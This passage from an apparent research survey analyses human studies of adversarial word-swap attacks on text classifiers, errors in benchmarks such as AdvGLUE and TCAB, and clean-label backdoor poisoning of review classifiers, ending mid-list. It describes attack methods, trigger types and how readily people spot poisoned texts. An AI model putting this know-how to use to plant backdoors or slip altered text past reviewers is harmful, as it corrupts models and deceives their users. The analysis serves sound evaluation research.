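So most of the original success had depended on swaps that the stricter settings exclude. The word threshold had the largest effect. With only this threshold removed, the attack succeeded on 53% to 87% of texts, depending on the dataset. Removing only the grammar check raised success by less than two percentage points. TextFooler had looked stronger than GeneticAttack in earlier work, but under the same constraints GeneticAttack's search did slightly better, succeeding on 12.0% of film reviews against 10.6% for TextFooler's.

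The low success rates probably somewhat underestimate what an attacker could achieve. Hauser and colleagues point out that their raters accepted some swaps with similarities well below 0.9, which a fixed threshold discards. An attacker who could recognise these acceptable swaps would succeed more often.

### A survey of nine attacks

Dyrmishi and colleagues ran a much larger survey in 2023. They used nine attacks against classifiers trained on film reviews from IMDb and Rotten Tomatoes and service reviews from Yelp. They then sampled about 3,000 of the 25,283 altered texts that fooled the classifiers. Each text had at most 50 words, and the sample covered every level of alteration from 5% to 40% of the words. The 378 participants came partly from Prolific, an online recruitment service, and partly from LinkedIn and university networks.

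The questionnaire had three parts. Participants first judged single texts for sentiment, grammar, clarity and signs of alteration. They then tried to identify the changed words in four more altered texts, knowing how many words had been changed. Finally, they compared those four texts with the originals, checking for new errors and lost meaning.

Participants gave 71.86% of the altered texts the class recorded in the dataset, compared with 88.78% of the originals. The paper describes the other 28.14% as texts that readers would put in a different class, but readers also disagreed with the dataset on 11.22% of the originals. A rough correction is possible. Suppose that a share f of the altered texts reverse their sentiment, the rest keep it, and readers make mistakes as often as they do on originals. Then:

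0.7186 = (1 − f) × 0.8878 + f × 0.1122

This gives f ≈ 0.22, so the attacks reversed the sentiment of roughly one text in five. (Some alterations probably just muddled the text, which this model ignores.)

Participants were suspicious of 60.33% of altered texts and 21.43% of originals. Those who knew how many words had been changed found 52.38% of them. Judging from the published distribution of texts, the programs had changed about a quarter of the words on average, so participants guessing at random would have found about a quarter of the changed words.

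Readers rated altered texts less clear than originals, with averages of 2.60 and 3.44 on the four-point scale. The less clear they found an altered text, the more likely they were to suspect it. They suspected 86.8% of the altered texts they rated least clear, 75.7% and 56.7% at the next two levels, and 25.5% of those they rated very clear, which is close to the rate for ordinary reviews. But the same person gave both answers within a short time, so someone who noticed one odd word may have marked the text down on both questions. These results don't show that making a text clearer would by itself remove suspicion.

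Participants' proficiency in English made little difference to their sentiment labels. Those with professional proficiency suspected more of the altered texts (64.6%) than native speakers did (57.0%), so a panel of only native speakers wouldn't necessarily suspect more of them.

### Grammar checkers and human readers

Morris and colleagues preferred to judge grammar with software, which detected errors that people rarely make. One LanguageTool rule flags "a" before a plural, as in "a grates, lanky flick". It found 20 such errors in their original texts and 294 in the altered versions.

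Readers report more errors than software detects, though. In the 2023 survey, LanguageTool detected errors in 17.7% of the altered texts, while participants who saw both versions said that the alteration had introduced errors in 40.6%. Part of the difference may be that people use the term "grammatical error" more broadly. For example, TextFooler changed a film review's "surprisingly romantic ride" to "surprisingly sappy motorbike". This breaks no rule of grammar, but a participant who has to answer "yes", "no" or "not sure" may well report it as an error.

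Dyrmishi and colleagues' figures probably support the idea that grammatical errors make a text look less natural, although they concluded that errors have no such effect. The questionnaire asked whether each text respected the rules of grammar, so "yes" should mean that it had no errors. Readers suspected 44.6% of the texts for which they answered "yes" and 73.0% of those for which they answered "no". The paper treats "yes" as a report of an error, which reverses the result.

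Other results in the paper also suggest a mix-up. As the paper interprets the answers, the CLARE attack produced the most texts containing errors (53.8%) but the fewest with newly introduced errors (16.4%), while BERTAttack produced the fewest containing errors (23.7%) but the most with new ones (55.4%). Across all nine attacks, the correlation between the two measures is −0.91, though one would expect it to be positive. The paper also reports that people found fewer errors as the number of altered words rose, while LanguageTool found more. Reversing the answers to the first grammar question removes all of these oddities. The 40.6% figure comes from a different question and is not affected.

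### Words that fit and words that mean the same

The attacks differ greatly in how often they preserve a text's class and how often they make readers suspicious. The last column gives readers' average rating, on a scale of 1 to 4, of whether the altered text preserved the original's meaning.

| Attack | Class kept (%) | Suspicion rate (%) | Meaning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGA | 87.5 | 59.1 | 2.58 |
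| Kuleshov | 86.8 | 63.9 | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | 85.9 | 61.5 | 2.47 |
| FGA | 84.2 | 46.5 | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8 | 65.5 | 2.09 |
| BERTAttack | 71.1 | 63.9 | 2.07 |
| PSO | 63.5 | 68.5 | 1.99 |
| BAE | 55.4 | 50.6 | 1.7 |
| CLARE | 55.4 | 55.9 | 1.7 |
| Unaltered text | 88.8 | 21.4 | – |

BAE was among the attacks readers suspected least, but they identified the right class only slightly more often than chance. This is because BAE hides a word and uses BERT, a language model trained to fill gaps in text, to find replacements that fit the sentence but may change its meaning. In "The service was ___", both "excellent" and "terrible" fit, so replacing one with the other reverses the meaning while the sentence still reads smoothly. CLARE and BERTAttack, which also use a gap-filling model, were also in the lower half for keeping the class.

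The search for a successful attack probably makes this worse. The program keeps trying words until the classifier changes its answer, and reversing the sentiment is one of the surest ways to change a good classifier's answer. The program then records a success even though the classifier is right. By the same rough correction as before, the sentiment was reversed in about 43% of BAE's texts and about 4% of TextFooler's.

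BAE requires a minimum similarity between the original and altered sentences, but this is not enough to preserve meaning. When Hauser and colleagues asked people whether individual word swaps preserved the meaning, BAE's swaps averaged 1.85 out of 7 in context. This was the lowest score of the four attacks tested, even though BAE had the strictest limit on sentence similarity.

TextFooler replaces words with others of similar meaning, so it usually keeps the sentiment, but it often picks the wrong sense or an odd register. When readers see "gargantuan character interaction", for example, they can still guess that the reviewer was pleased, but they can also tell that the wording is wrong.

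The evidence for a difference between the two attacks is much stronger for class preservation than for suspicion. The published counts imply 233 ratings for BAE and 192 for TextFooler in this part of the survey. TextFooler kept the class 30.5 percentage points more often than BAE (95% confidence interval about 22 to 39). BAE's suspicion rate was 10.9 points lower than TextFooler's (about 1.5 to 20), but this difference would not be significant at the 1% level that Dyrmishi and colleagues used for their own tests.

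An attack can choose swaps that both keep the meaning and fit their context. FGA kept the class 84.2% of the time and had the lowest suspicion rate of the nine attacks. It is a faster version of GeneticAttack that limits replacements to words of similar meaning and uses a language model to test whether they suit the context. PSO did badly on both measures. Across the nine attacks, the correlation between keeping the class and arousing suspicion is only 0.09.

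FGA had an advantage in the survey because it changes at most 20% of the words, while most of the other attacks changed up to 40%, and readers became more suspicious as more words changed. But IGA has the same 20% limit, and readers suspected 59.1% of its texts, so the limit can't fully explain FGA's result. Readers still suspected FGA's texts more than twice as often as ordinary reviews.

An altered text can keep its class much more easily than its meaning. Hauser and colleagues counted an altered text as valid only if every swap in it preserved the meaning, with an average rating of at least 5 out of 7. If swaps are independent and a share q of them meet that standard, a text with i swaps is valid with probability qⁱ. For TextFooler, q was 0.24, so the probability is 24% for one swap, 6% for two and 1.4% for three. Averaging over the number of swaps each attack actually made gives about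 4% valid texts for TextFooler and about 1% for BAE.

That 4% is compatible with the 85.9% for class in the other survey, because a negative review can lose or distort several details and still be plainly negative. The higher figure is the relevant one for testing a sentiment classifier, but it would be a poor guide if the altered text had to convey specific information, such as an address or a claim in a fake news story.

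### When people choose the words

People might choose substitute words better than algorithms do under the same rules. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, asked 43 online workers to change single words in IMDb reviews so that a classifier would get the sentiment wrong. The workers could not add or delete words, had to preserve the meaning and grammar, and saw the classifier's response after each attempt. Other people then rated the sentiment and naturalness of the edited reviews and of texts from four algorithms.

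The workers fooled the classifier with 48.8% of the 170 reviews, but only 58% of those successes kept their original sentiment, compared with 82% for both BAE and SememePSO (the PSO attack in the earlier table), 86% for the genetic attack and 93% for TextFooler. When the workers failed to fool the classifier, 90% of their texts kept the sentiment. This suggests that many workers succeeded by changing the review's meaning, despite their instructions. The live feedback may have encouraged this, since it showed whether the classifier's prediction had changed but not whether a reader's judgement would have.

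The workers' successful texts were not significantly more natural than the algorithms' either. This comparison covers only texts that kept their sentiment, and fewer than 50 of the workers' successful texts did. The confidence intervals are wide enough to include a moderate difference in either direction. Still, the experiment makes it less likely that clumsy algorithms are the only problem. Replacing single words without changing the rest of the sentence may leave few good options.

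BAE's 82% here is far above its 55.4% in the 2023 survey, which may be because the texts here are longer. One IMDb review complained about "one of the dullest movies" the writer had seen, and TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest". Raters still gave the review the lowest possible sentiment score, presumably because the rest of it was clearly negative. The texts in the 2023 survey were under 50 words, which leaves less room for such context. The percentage of texts that keep their class therefore depends partly on the dataset, and figures for the same attack on short and long texts are not directly comparable.

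Rewriting whole sentences gives an attacker more freedom than substituting words, and language models are now good at it. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) had people and the model Llama 3.3 paraphrase personal stories to mislead a classifier trained to tell true accounts from invented ones. A separate group of 349 raters judged whether each version followed realistically from a three-sentence summary of the original. The human rewrites scored lower than the originals, so the team discarded the worst 70 of 293 (23.89%). The model's rewrites did not score lower, and the team discarded none of them for being unrealistic.

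A three-sentence summary can confirm only that a rewrite kept the gist, so a rewrite that changed many details might still pass. Readers' labels in this study also could not show whether a rewritten story still belonged to its original class, because people detect lies barely better than chance. A story's truth depends on what happened to its author, so the closest substitute is to check whether the rewrite kept the story's meaning.

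### Degrees of suspicion

*Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, *Computational Linguistics*, 2025) measures how strongly readers suspect that a text was altered, which a yes-or-no question would not capture. It reports 3,715 ratings of film reviews on a five-point scale, from 1 ("very confident" that a person wrote the text unaided) to 5 ("very confident" that a computer altered it). Original reviews averaged 2.05 and altered ones 2.42. Among the four attacks, the genetic attack averaged 2.23, TextFooler 2.24, an attack that introduces misspellings 2.55, and BAE 2.68.

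Readers were more suspicious of BAE's text than of TextFooler's, the reverse of the 2023 result, and this time the difference was statistically significant. Tonni and colleagues don't know why. The 2023 gap was uncertain, so it would be unwise to treat BAE's low suspicion rate as established. There is better evidence that BAE does poorly at preserving the class.

The suspicion rate also depends heavily on the cut-off. If only ratings of 4 and 5 count as suspicion, the rate is 27% for altered texts and 17% for originals. If every rating above 1 counts, the rates are 71% and 61%. Tonni and colleagues note that the second cut-off gives 69% across all texts, which is closer to the 60.33% in the earlier survey. But the 60.33% was for altered texts only, and the earlier rate for originals was 21.43%, far below the 61% here. The gap between altered and original texts is about 10 points at either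 cut-off, compared with 39 in the earlier survey.

The proportion of altered texts might explain some of this. Raters saw four altered texts for every original but didn't know it. In a smaller follow-up, the instructions said that most of the texts were altered, and the average rating rose from 2.35 to 2.60, but the ranking of the attacks stayed the same. Comparisons between attacks therefore seem more reliable than absolute levels of suspicion, at least within one study.

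Raters often disagreed about individual texts. Of the 315 texts that had three raters, only 43 got the same rating from all three. The average distance from the middle rating was 0.61, on a scale from 0 (perfect agreement) to 1.33 (the greatest possible disagreement). Three colleagues of the researchers, who did not know the purpose of the study, disagreed about as much (0.65), so carelessness among the online workers is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

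This disagreement makes suspicion hard to predict. The team's best model combined a version of BERT trained on the ratings with a second model using 322 numerical features, including suspicion scores from GPT-4. Its predictions correlated with the human ratings at 0.515, which corresponds to about 27% of the variation between texts. For BAE's texts alone, the correlation was only 0.15. These correlations are too weak for the model to replace human readers, particularly for BAE, whose texts readers find so hard to agree on.

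Standard measures of similarity between the original and altered texts were far worse at predicting suspicion. BLEU, which counts shared sequences of words, had a correlation of −0.06 with suspicion, and the best of these measures reached only −0.14. This makes sense because readers of a single text have no original to compare it with, and one absurd word can make them suspicious even if everything else is unchanged.

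### Whether naturalness matters

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) argue in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* that attackers often don't need natural text, contrary to the assumption behind all this effort. Someone who posts abuse on a website wants it to get past the filter and wants its target to understand it, but doesn't care whether the target notices odd spelling or stray words. The paper therefore treats fooling the detector, preserving the harmful meaning and needing few attempts as primary goals, and small changes, low perplexity and good grammar as secondary ones. Naturalness matters even less if only software will process the text.

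Chen and colleagues accept that an attack must preserve the message, since abuse that no longer reads as abuse has failed. They also agree that spam and fake news work better if they are fluent, and say they would give up naturalness only where it conflicts with a more important goal.

Tonni and colleagues reply that some attacks have to fool a reader. A fake review is useless if customers dismiss it as machine-made, and a phishing email that gets past the spam filter still has to look plausible, because security courses teach people to watch for clumsy writing. Dyrmishi and colleagues ask researchers to state which system an attack targets and to choose their criteria accordingly. Morris and colleagues had already described an opposite case, in which people who download an illegal copy of a document know that someone has altered it to escape detection and don't mind, as long as they can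 read it.

These positions are compatible because the standard an attack must meet depends on who reads the text and what that reader wants. A customer reading a fake review and a moderator checking for tampering can both defeat an attack by becoming suspicious. The moderator sets a higher standard than the customer because moderators look for signs of alteration, while the target of an abusive message sets almost no standard.

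Chen and colleagues also object that researchers claim to study security but mostly test their attacks on tasks such as sentiment analysis, where few real attackers have anything to gain. This objection is harder to answer, because the surveys by Morris, Dyrmishi, Mozes, Tonni and their colleagues all asked readers about reviews. Their results are good evidence of how readers react to swapped words in reviews, but the percentages may be quite different for abusive posts, scam emails or false news.

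## Benchmarks that had attacked text labelled again

Two benchmarks, AdvGLUE and TCAB, cover questions, tweets and abusive comments as well as reviews. Both attacked classifiers on several datasets and then paid people to label the altered texts again. A benchmark is a fixed set of texts for comparing models, so its labels have to be right. If an attack changes a text's class but the benchmark keeps the old label, a model that classifies the text correctly is marked wrong.

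### How AdvGLUE selected its texts

*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) applied 14 attack methods to five tasks from GLUE, a standard set of language tests. The tasks are to decide whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative (SST-2), whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing (QQP), whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI and RTE), and whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI).

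The team generated word swaps, typos and sentence rewrites against three targets: BERT, its successor RoBERTa, and an ensemble of RoBERTa models. Each altered text that fooled its target then had to pass four filters, in this order:

1. Transfer: the text also had to fool the other two targets.
2. Similarity: word-level attacks could change at most 15% of the words. For rewritten sentences, the team kept those that an automatic measure scored as most similar to the originals.
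3. Agreement: at least four of five annotators had to choose the same label.
4. Label preservation: that label had to match the original one.

The annotators were online workers who had first practised on unaltered examples and labelled at least 85% of them correctly. Between 33 and 70 of 100 workers qualified, depending on the task.

None of the filters tests naturalness. One film review that passed describes an idea as "far smaller funny than the original", where the source had "far less funny". The altered phrase is unnatural, but the review is still clearly negative.

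About a third of the test set (1,760 of 4,978 texts) did not go through the filters. These are examples that people wrote by hand or from templates, and texts with an irrelevant addition such as a random web address. Wang and colleagues considered them valid either by design or because earlier projects had checked them.

### What the 90% figure includes

Wang and colleagues conclude that around 90% of the generated examples either change the original meaning or mislead human annotators. They also say that only about 10% of the examples got at least four votes for the original label. Both statements are misleading because the annotators never saw most of the rejected texts.

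According to the appendix to *Adversarial GLUE*, the transfer filter removed 61.5% of the texts from word-level attacks on SST-2 and the similarity filter removed 16.0%, which left 22.5% for the annotators. The annotators disagreed too much about 8.1% and gave a new label to 3.9%, so 10.4% of all the texts remained. A text that fools BERT but not RoBERTa fails the transfer filter, even though it may be a good adversarial example against BERT.

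The table shows what percentage of the texts that reached human readers passed both human filters, calculated from the figures in the appendix.

| Attack | SST-2 | MNLI | RTE | QNLI | QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger (typos) | 78 | 65 | 74 | 46 | 55 |
| CompAttack (several methods combined) | 50 | 17 | 41 | 29 | 26 |
| BERT-ATTACK (words that fit the context) | 48 | 20 | 32 | 24 | 17 |
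| TextFooler (near-synonyms) | 37 | 22 | 43 | 25 | 29 |
| SememePSO (words with related meanings) | 35 | 23 | 32 | 28 | 29 |
| Average | 47 | 29 | 42 | 30 | 32 |

So 29% to 47% of the texts survived human review, depending on the task, rather than 10%. TextBugger did best on every task, probably because readers can usually tell which word a typo stands for. This advantage doesn't show in the overall rejection rates for SST-2, which are between 87% and 91% for all five attacks. The automatic filters rejected most of TextBugger's texts, whereas the annotators rejected more of the other attacks' texts.

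Attacked film reviews kept their original labels more often than attacked sentence pairs did, perhaps because the labels of sentence pairs depend more on detail. For example, "a man is playing a guitar" implies "a man is playing an instrument", but if "guitar" is changed to "game", the first sentence no longer implies the second.

### What a four-vote rule does

The share that survives also depends on the voting rule. Suppose that five annotators judge independently and each gives the right label with probability p. The chance that at least four of them are right is:

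p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p)

For a rule that needs only three votes, one adds 10p³(1 − p)². The results are as follows:

| Each annotator is right | Three votes needed | Four votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 99% pass | 92% pass |
| 80% | 94% | 74% |
| 70% | 84% | 53% |
| 60% | 68% | 34% |

If annotators are right 80% of the time, the four-vote rule rejects about a quarter of the texts even when nobody has attacked them. The rule is sensible for building a benchmark, since rejecting a good example does little harm and accepting a bad one does lasting harm, but it is a poor way to measure how often attacks destroy labels because it counts ordinary disagreement as damage. In all five tasks, more of the texts from AdvGLUE's word-level attacks were rejected because annotators disagreed than because a majority chose a new label.

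Allowing for ordinary disagreement requires a baseline on unaltered text, and AdvGLUE has only a partial one. Its qualified workers labelled 100 unaltered examples per task and were right 89.2% of the time on SST-2 and 80.4% on MNLI. Combining their answers by vote raised accuracy to 95.0% and 85.0%. The appendix doesn't report how many of the unaltered examples would have passed the four-vote rule.

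If the MNLI errors had been independent, a majority of five would have been right about 95% of the time, not 85%. The workers must often have made the same mistakes, either because the text was ambiguous or because the dataset's label was wrong. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) lists several original RTE examples whose labels appear to be incorrect or at least highly misleading. An attack on such an example fails the last filter if the annotators label it correctly, even though the attack didn't change the correct label.

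If panels of five matched the vote results, at most about 95% of unaltered examples from SST-2 and 85% from MNLI could pass the four-vote rule. Dividing the survival rates by these limits gives 49% for SST-2 and 34% for MNLI, so MNLI's weaker baseline explains only a little of the gap between the two tasks.

Two other quality figures for AdvGLUE are weaker evidence than they seem. Agreement on SST-2, measured by kappa, rose from 0.26 before filtering to 0.52 after, but removing the texts that divide annotators would raise kappa in almost any dataset. The average "human accuracy" of 85% to 92% is how often one random annotator matches a majority that includes that annotator. When at least four of five annotators agree, the expected result is at least 80%, regardless of the text.

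### TCAB's results for abuse and sentiment

*TCAB* (Asthana, Xie and colleagues, 2022) is a much larger benchmark, with more than 1.5 million successful attacks. It is mainly for training systems that detect an attack and identify the method behind it. The attacks were generated by running twelve attack methods against three classifiers on six datasets, three for sentiment and three for abuse.

The sample contained 30 successful attacks for each combination of attack, classifier and dataset, or 15 for the long IMDb reviews. Five online workers rated each of the 5,581 sampled texts from 1 to 5, where 5 meant strongly positive in the sentiment datasets and strongly toxic in the abuse datasets. An abusive text counted as keeping its label if its median rating was above 3. A positive or negative text counted if its median was on the side of 3 that matched its label, and a neutral tweet counted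 if its median was exactly 3.

| Dataset | Type of text | Labels kept (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Climate Change | tweets (sentiment) | 48.3 |
| IMDb | film reviews (sentiment) | 52.4 |
| SST-2 | film reviews (sentiment) | 50.7 |
| Wikipedia | discussion comments (abuse) | 81.2 |
| Hatebase | tweets (abuse) | 80.7 |
| Civil Comments | comments on news sites (abuse) | 81.3 |

With five raters, a median above 3 means that at least three chose 4 or 5, so TCAB's rule is more lenient than AdvGLUE's. Under the simple model above, the similar figures of 47% for SST-2 in AdvGLUE and 50.7% here correspond to raters who were right about 67% and 50% of the time. The texts also differ, because AdvGLUE's annotators saw only those that had passed the automatic filters.

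TCAB has no baseline. It includes 909,987 unaltered texts, but Asthana and colleagues report no human ratings for any of them.

### Why abusive texts seem to keep their class

Asthana and colleagues report the gap between abuse and sentiment but don't explain it. The gap may arise because abuse often depends on several words, while the sentiment of a short review may depend on one. In one of their examples, an attack changes "moron" to "moon", but the comment is still abusive because it goes on to call its readers fools with no brains. In another, an attack changes "the acting is amateurish" to "the acting is enthusiastic", which removes all of the original criticism.

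The explanation fits these examples better than it fits the results as a whole. IMDb reviews average 231 words and SST-2 texts 19, so IMDb reviews should have far more words left to carry their sentiment. Yet texts from both datasets kept their labels about half the time. The Hatebase tweets average 14 words and kept their labels as often as the longer Wikipedia comments did.

The design of the test could also have produced the gap. The team attacked only toxic texts in the abuse datasets, so "toxic" was always the original label. If raters had ignored the text and given 81% of all items a median above 3, the abuse datasets would have kept 81% of their labels. A sentiment dataset with equal numbers of positive and negative texts would have kept at most 50%, because 81% of the positive texts and at most 19% of the negative ones would have kept theirs. These figures are very close to what TCAB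 found.

The raters can't have ignored the text entirely, because the SST-2 results vary widely between attacks. Only 31% of BAE's texts kept their label, compared with 67% for one version of TextBugger. With about 90 texts per attack, that difference is too large to be explained by chance. Other surveys also found that BAE often reverses sentiment.

Still, some of the figures are suspiciously low. TextFooler's altered IMDb reviews kept their label only 41% of the time, whereas raters in the 2021 experiment by Mozes and colleagues judged that 93% of them kept their sentiment. DeepWordBug changes only a few characters per word, yet its altered SST-2 texts kept their label just 58% of the time. Careless rating or a habit of scoring high probably accounts for some of the gap between abuse and sentiment, and ratings of harmless comments and unaltered reviews would have shown how much.

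Later evidence supports the high figure for abuse. In *TaeBench*, Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2024) ran 25 attack variants on toxic Wikipedia comments and offensive tweets, partly from the same sources as TCAB. Three annotators judged a sample of 200 altered texts, and a fourth settled any disagreement. The annotators found 88.5% of the texts still toxic and 79.6% natural. But every text in this sample had also started out toxic, so the test shares TCAB's weakness.

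### Correcting an attack success rate

Because an attack success rate also counts texts whose true class has changed, lost labels inflate it. To correct for this, one can calculate:

corrected success rate = success rate × share of successful texts that keep their class

In TCAB, TextFooler succeeded on 94% of SST-2 texts, and raters confirmed the original label for 43% of the sampled successes. At those rates, about 40 of every 100 texts would fool the classifier and keep their original label. DeepWordBug succeeded on 79%, but 58% of its sampled successes kept their label, which gives 46 out of 100. This correction removes TextFooler's 15-point lead, though the samples are too small to show that DeepWordBug is better. Both corrected rates are probably too low, because without a baseline for rater error, raters' mistakes count as lost labels.

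The multiplication is valid only if people judged the successful attacks, as they did for TCAB. Failed attacks tend to keep the original class more often, so including them makes the corrected rate too high. The experiment by Mozes and colleagues shows by how much. Its 170 edited reviews divide roughly as follows:

| | Reviews | Kept their sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Fooled the classifier | 83 | 48 (58%) |
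| Did not fool it | 87 | 78 (90%) |
| All | 170 | 126 (74%) |

The correct rate is 48 out of 170, or 28%. Multiplying the 49% success rate by the 74% for all reviews gives 36%, which is too high.

AdvGLUE's human results can't be used to correct its success rates in this way either, because annotators saw only texts that had passed the automatic filters. The transfer filter may favour texts whose true class has changed, since these should fool every good classifier, while the similarity filter favours small changes, which are more likely to preserve the class. These effects are opposite, and their sizes are unknown. Wang and colleagues instead report a "curated" success rate, which counts only texts that passed all four filters. It averages 6.5% on SST-2, compared with 63.5% before filtering. The curated rate measures how efficiently an attack produces material for the benchmark, and it understates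 how often the attack fools a single classifier without changing the label.

### How later studies have used the benchmarks

*DecodingTrust* (2023), an evaluation of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, extended AdvGLUE with AdvGLUE++, which contains word-level attacks made against three newer language models, including Alpaca. Its description of AdvGLUE++ says the alterations preserve meaning but mentions no relabelling by people. GPT-4 scored about 78% on AdvGLUE and between 56% and 63% on the three parts of AdvGLUE++.

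Some of that fall may be due to wrong labels. On QQP, GPT-4 scored 92% on AdvGLUE but only 23% on the AdvGLUE++ question pairs made to attack Alpaca, where guessing would give about 50%. GPT-4 may share Alpaca's weaknesses, but it may also have correctly classified many pairs whose labels were no longer right. The second explanation is plausible because AdvGLUE's annotators accepted only 32% of the word-level QQP examples they reviewed, but settling the question would require people to relabel the AdvGLUE++ pairs.

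Later studies have continued to score models against the recorded labels. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) measures robustness as the fall in accuracy from the original GLUE texts to AdvGLUE++, with the same label for both versions:

accuracy drop = (1/N) × Σ ( 1[f(x) = y] − 1[f(x′) = y] )

Here f is the model, x the original text, x′ the altered text and y the recorded label. Each bracket equals 1 if the model's answer matches the label and 0 otherwise. If the alteration changes the text's true class, a model that correctly changes its answer therefore appears less robust than one that keeps its original answer.

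*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 121 language models and based its adversarial robustness score on AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++. The 20 highest-ranked models overall, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, scored between 61.6 and 77.2 out of 100 on this measure. The paper describes the alterations as changing the "semantic intent" of the text, which would be a reason to change its label. It also calls AdvGLUE the "clean" condition and AdvGLUE++ the adversarial one, although both consist of altered text. One difference is that people checked the labels of most of AdvGLUE's machine-altered texts, so a lower score on AdvGLUE++ could reflect harder attacks, worse labels or both.

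Wrong labels matter more as models improve. If 20% of a test's labels no longer fit the text, a model that reads everything correctly will score only 80%. *Stands to Reason* (2025) found a similar effect in tests of whether models recognise idioms. When annotators re-examined the larger models' apparent errors, they judged many of the answers valid because the recorded label was wrong or the text was ambiguous.

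Filtering can remove some of the bad labels. Zhu and colleagues removed duplicates, ungrammatical texts, unnatural texts and texts that at least one of two models did not judge toxic. This raised the share that people called toxic from 88.5% to 94.2%, but it discarded 72% of the collection. The grammar check alone removed about 50,000 texts, yet readers did not find the remaining texts more natural. They accepted 81.6% before the check and 80.9% after. Asthana and colleagues acknowledge that a version of TCAB containing only texts checked by people would be useful, but say it would cost much more to make.

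## Poisoned film reviews that keep the right label, 2025

Wrong labels make a good model look bad in a benchmark and an attack look strong in a poisoning study. They also give anyone who reads the poisoned training data a reason to be suspicious, so the central question for clean-label poisoning is whether the recorded labels are right. *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison*, by Wencong You and Daniel Lowd, tested this with human readers in more detail than earlier studies had. Seven students judged film reviews altered in ten ways, and their answers often contradicted the automatic scores for the same alterations.

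### How a wrong label helps an attack

People can filter out mislabelled poisoned examples without knowing anything about backdoors. *Triggerless Backdoor Attack for NLP Tasks with Clean Labels* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives this as a reason to study poisoned examples with correct labels.

Wrong labels also strengthen the backdoor during training, because the model can't predict them from the text's content and has to rely on the trigger. *Kallima* shows how large this effect is by testing four kinds of trigger with both wrong and correct labels. The figures are attack success rates in percent.

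| Trigger | Film reviews, wrong labels | Film reviews, correct labels | News, wrong labels | News, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed characters | 87.7 | 54.4 | 69.3 | 40.9 |
| Rare word | 100 | 56.2 | 100 | 91.7 |
| Inserted sentence | 100 | 95.3 | 100 | 99.8 |
| Translation and back | 81.0 | 66.7 | 78.6 | 32.8 |

Correct labels reduce the attack's success by between almost nothing and 46 percentage points. A nominally clean-label attack that garbles many of its texts can therefore gain some of the advantage of wrong labels without the researchers noticing.

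Texts whose class changes when they are altered also inflate the attack success rate, so *BITE* (Gupta, Yan and Ren, 2022) checked labels. With 1% of the training data poisoned, rewriting reviews in biblical English succeeded 17.0% of the time, rewriting them to fit a fixed sentence structure 30.9%, and the paper's own word-level attack 62.8%. Readers judged that 80%, 62% and 78% of the altered texts, respectively, had kept their class.

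About 20% of the biblical rewrites and 38% of the structural ones had lost their original label, which is more than the attack's success rate in both cases. A classifier with no backdoor might have produced success rates as high by classifying those reviews correctly. That can't be true of the word-level attack, where lost labels could explain at most 22 of the 63 percentage points of success. Some of the lost labels are probably rater errors, but the study has no ratings of unaltered reviews to show how many. A simple control would be to run an unpoisoned classifier on the altered texts, as Chan and colleagues did in their dirty-label study of restaurant reviews.

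### Four earlier checks

*Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (You, Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) contains the largest of the earlier label checks. The table compares this check with the other three.

| Study | Texts and raters for labels | Measure for labels | Test of whether people notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gan and colleagues | 300 texts, 3 raters | share of labels judged correct | 40 altered texts among 160 clean |
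| *Kallima* | 60 texts per trigger, 5 raters | share of labels confirmed, averaged over raters | none |
| Gupta and colleagues | 60 texts | share that keep the original's label | 50 altered texts among 150 clean |
| You and colleagues | 600 texts, 5 raters | majority vote against the recorded label | none |

Only the 2023 study also had its raters label unaltered reviews, which kept it from relying on inaccurate raters. You and colleagues first hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and accepted only people with at least 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of 99%. Seven workers voted on each review. Their majority matched the recorded label for 103 of 199 unaltered reviews, about as many as random guessing would.

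At least six of the seven workers still chose the same label for 69 of those reviews, compared with about 25 if they had guessed at random, and in 27 of the 69 that label was wrong. High agreement among raters is therefore weak evidence that they read the texts. The team then gave the job to five graduate students, whose majority vote matched the label on 97 of 100 unaltered reviews and 80 of 100 syntactic rewrites. The crowd workers had scored 52% on the syntactic rewrites, which would have looked like severe damage from the attack without the unaltered reviews for comparison.

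The label scores from Gan and colleagues are also hard to interpret, because they may mostly reflect how much poison each attack used. Annotators found 100% of labels correct for the team's own attack on film reviews, 90% for syntactic rewriting and 76% for an inserted rare word. But the two rival attacks change labels on purpose, so nearly all of their poisoned texts should have had wrong labels. The figures make more sense if the annotators drew their sample from the whole training set, clean texts included. Gan and colleagues partly attribute their perfect score to having planted very few texts, which would only matter if the sample included clean ones. Their poison made up about 0.7% of the film reviews, so 100 texts sampled this way would contain fewer than one poisoned review on average.

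Both detection tests use macro F1, which averages raters' scores for identifying altered texts and for identifying clean ones. Guessing would score about 0.43 to 0.50 on these mixtures. On film reviews, Gan and colleagues report 0.57 for their attack, 0.65 for syntactic rewriting and 0.81 for rare words. Gupta and colleagues report 0.61 for their attack and 0.71 for syntactic rewriting.

Like accuracy, these scores can hide how many altered texts raters miss. Suppose raters see 40 altered texts and 160 clean ones. A rater who catches 10 altered texts and wrongly flags 10 clean ones has a macro F1 of 0.61. A rater who catches 30 and wrongly flags 60 has nearly the same score, 0.60, but misses only 10 altered texts, while the first rater misses 30.

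### Seven students and ten kinds of poison

You and Lowd report the share of poison that raters missed, which is easier to interpret. They recruited seven students at their university, all adult native speakers of English with no other part in the project, and paid them $18 an hour for three tasks:

1. Label 220 reviews as positive, negative or unclear. The set had 20 reviews for each alteration and 20 unaltered ones.
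2. Compare 20 original reviews with ten altered versions of each, and rate from 1 to 5 how close each version was in meaning, and how close in grammar and style.
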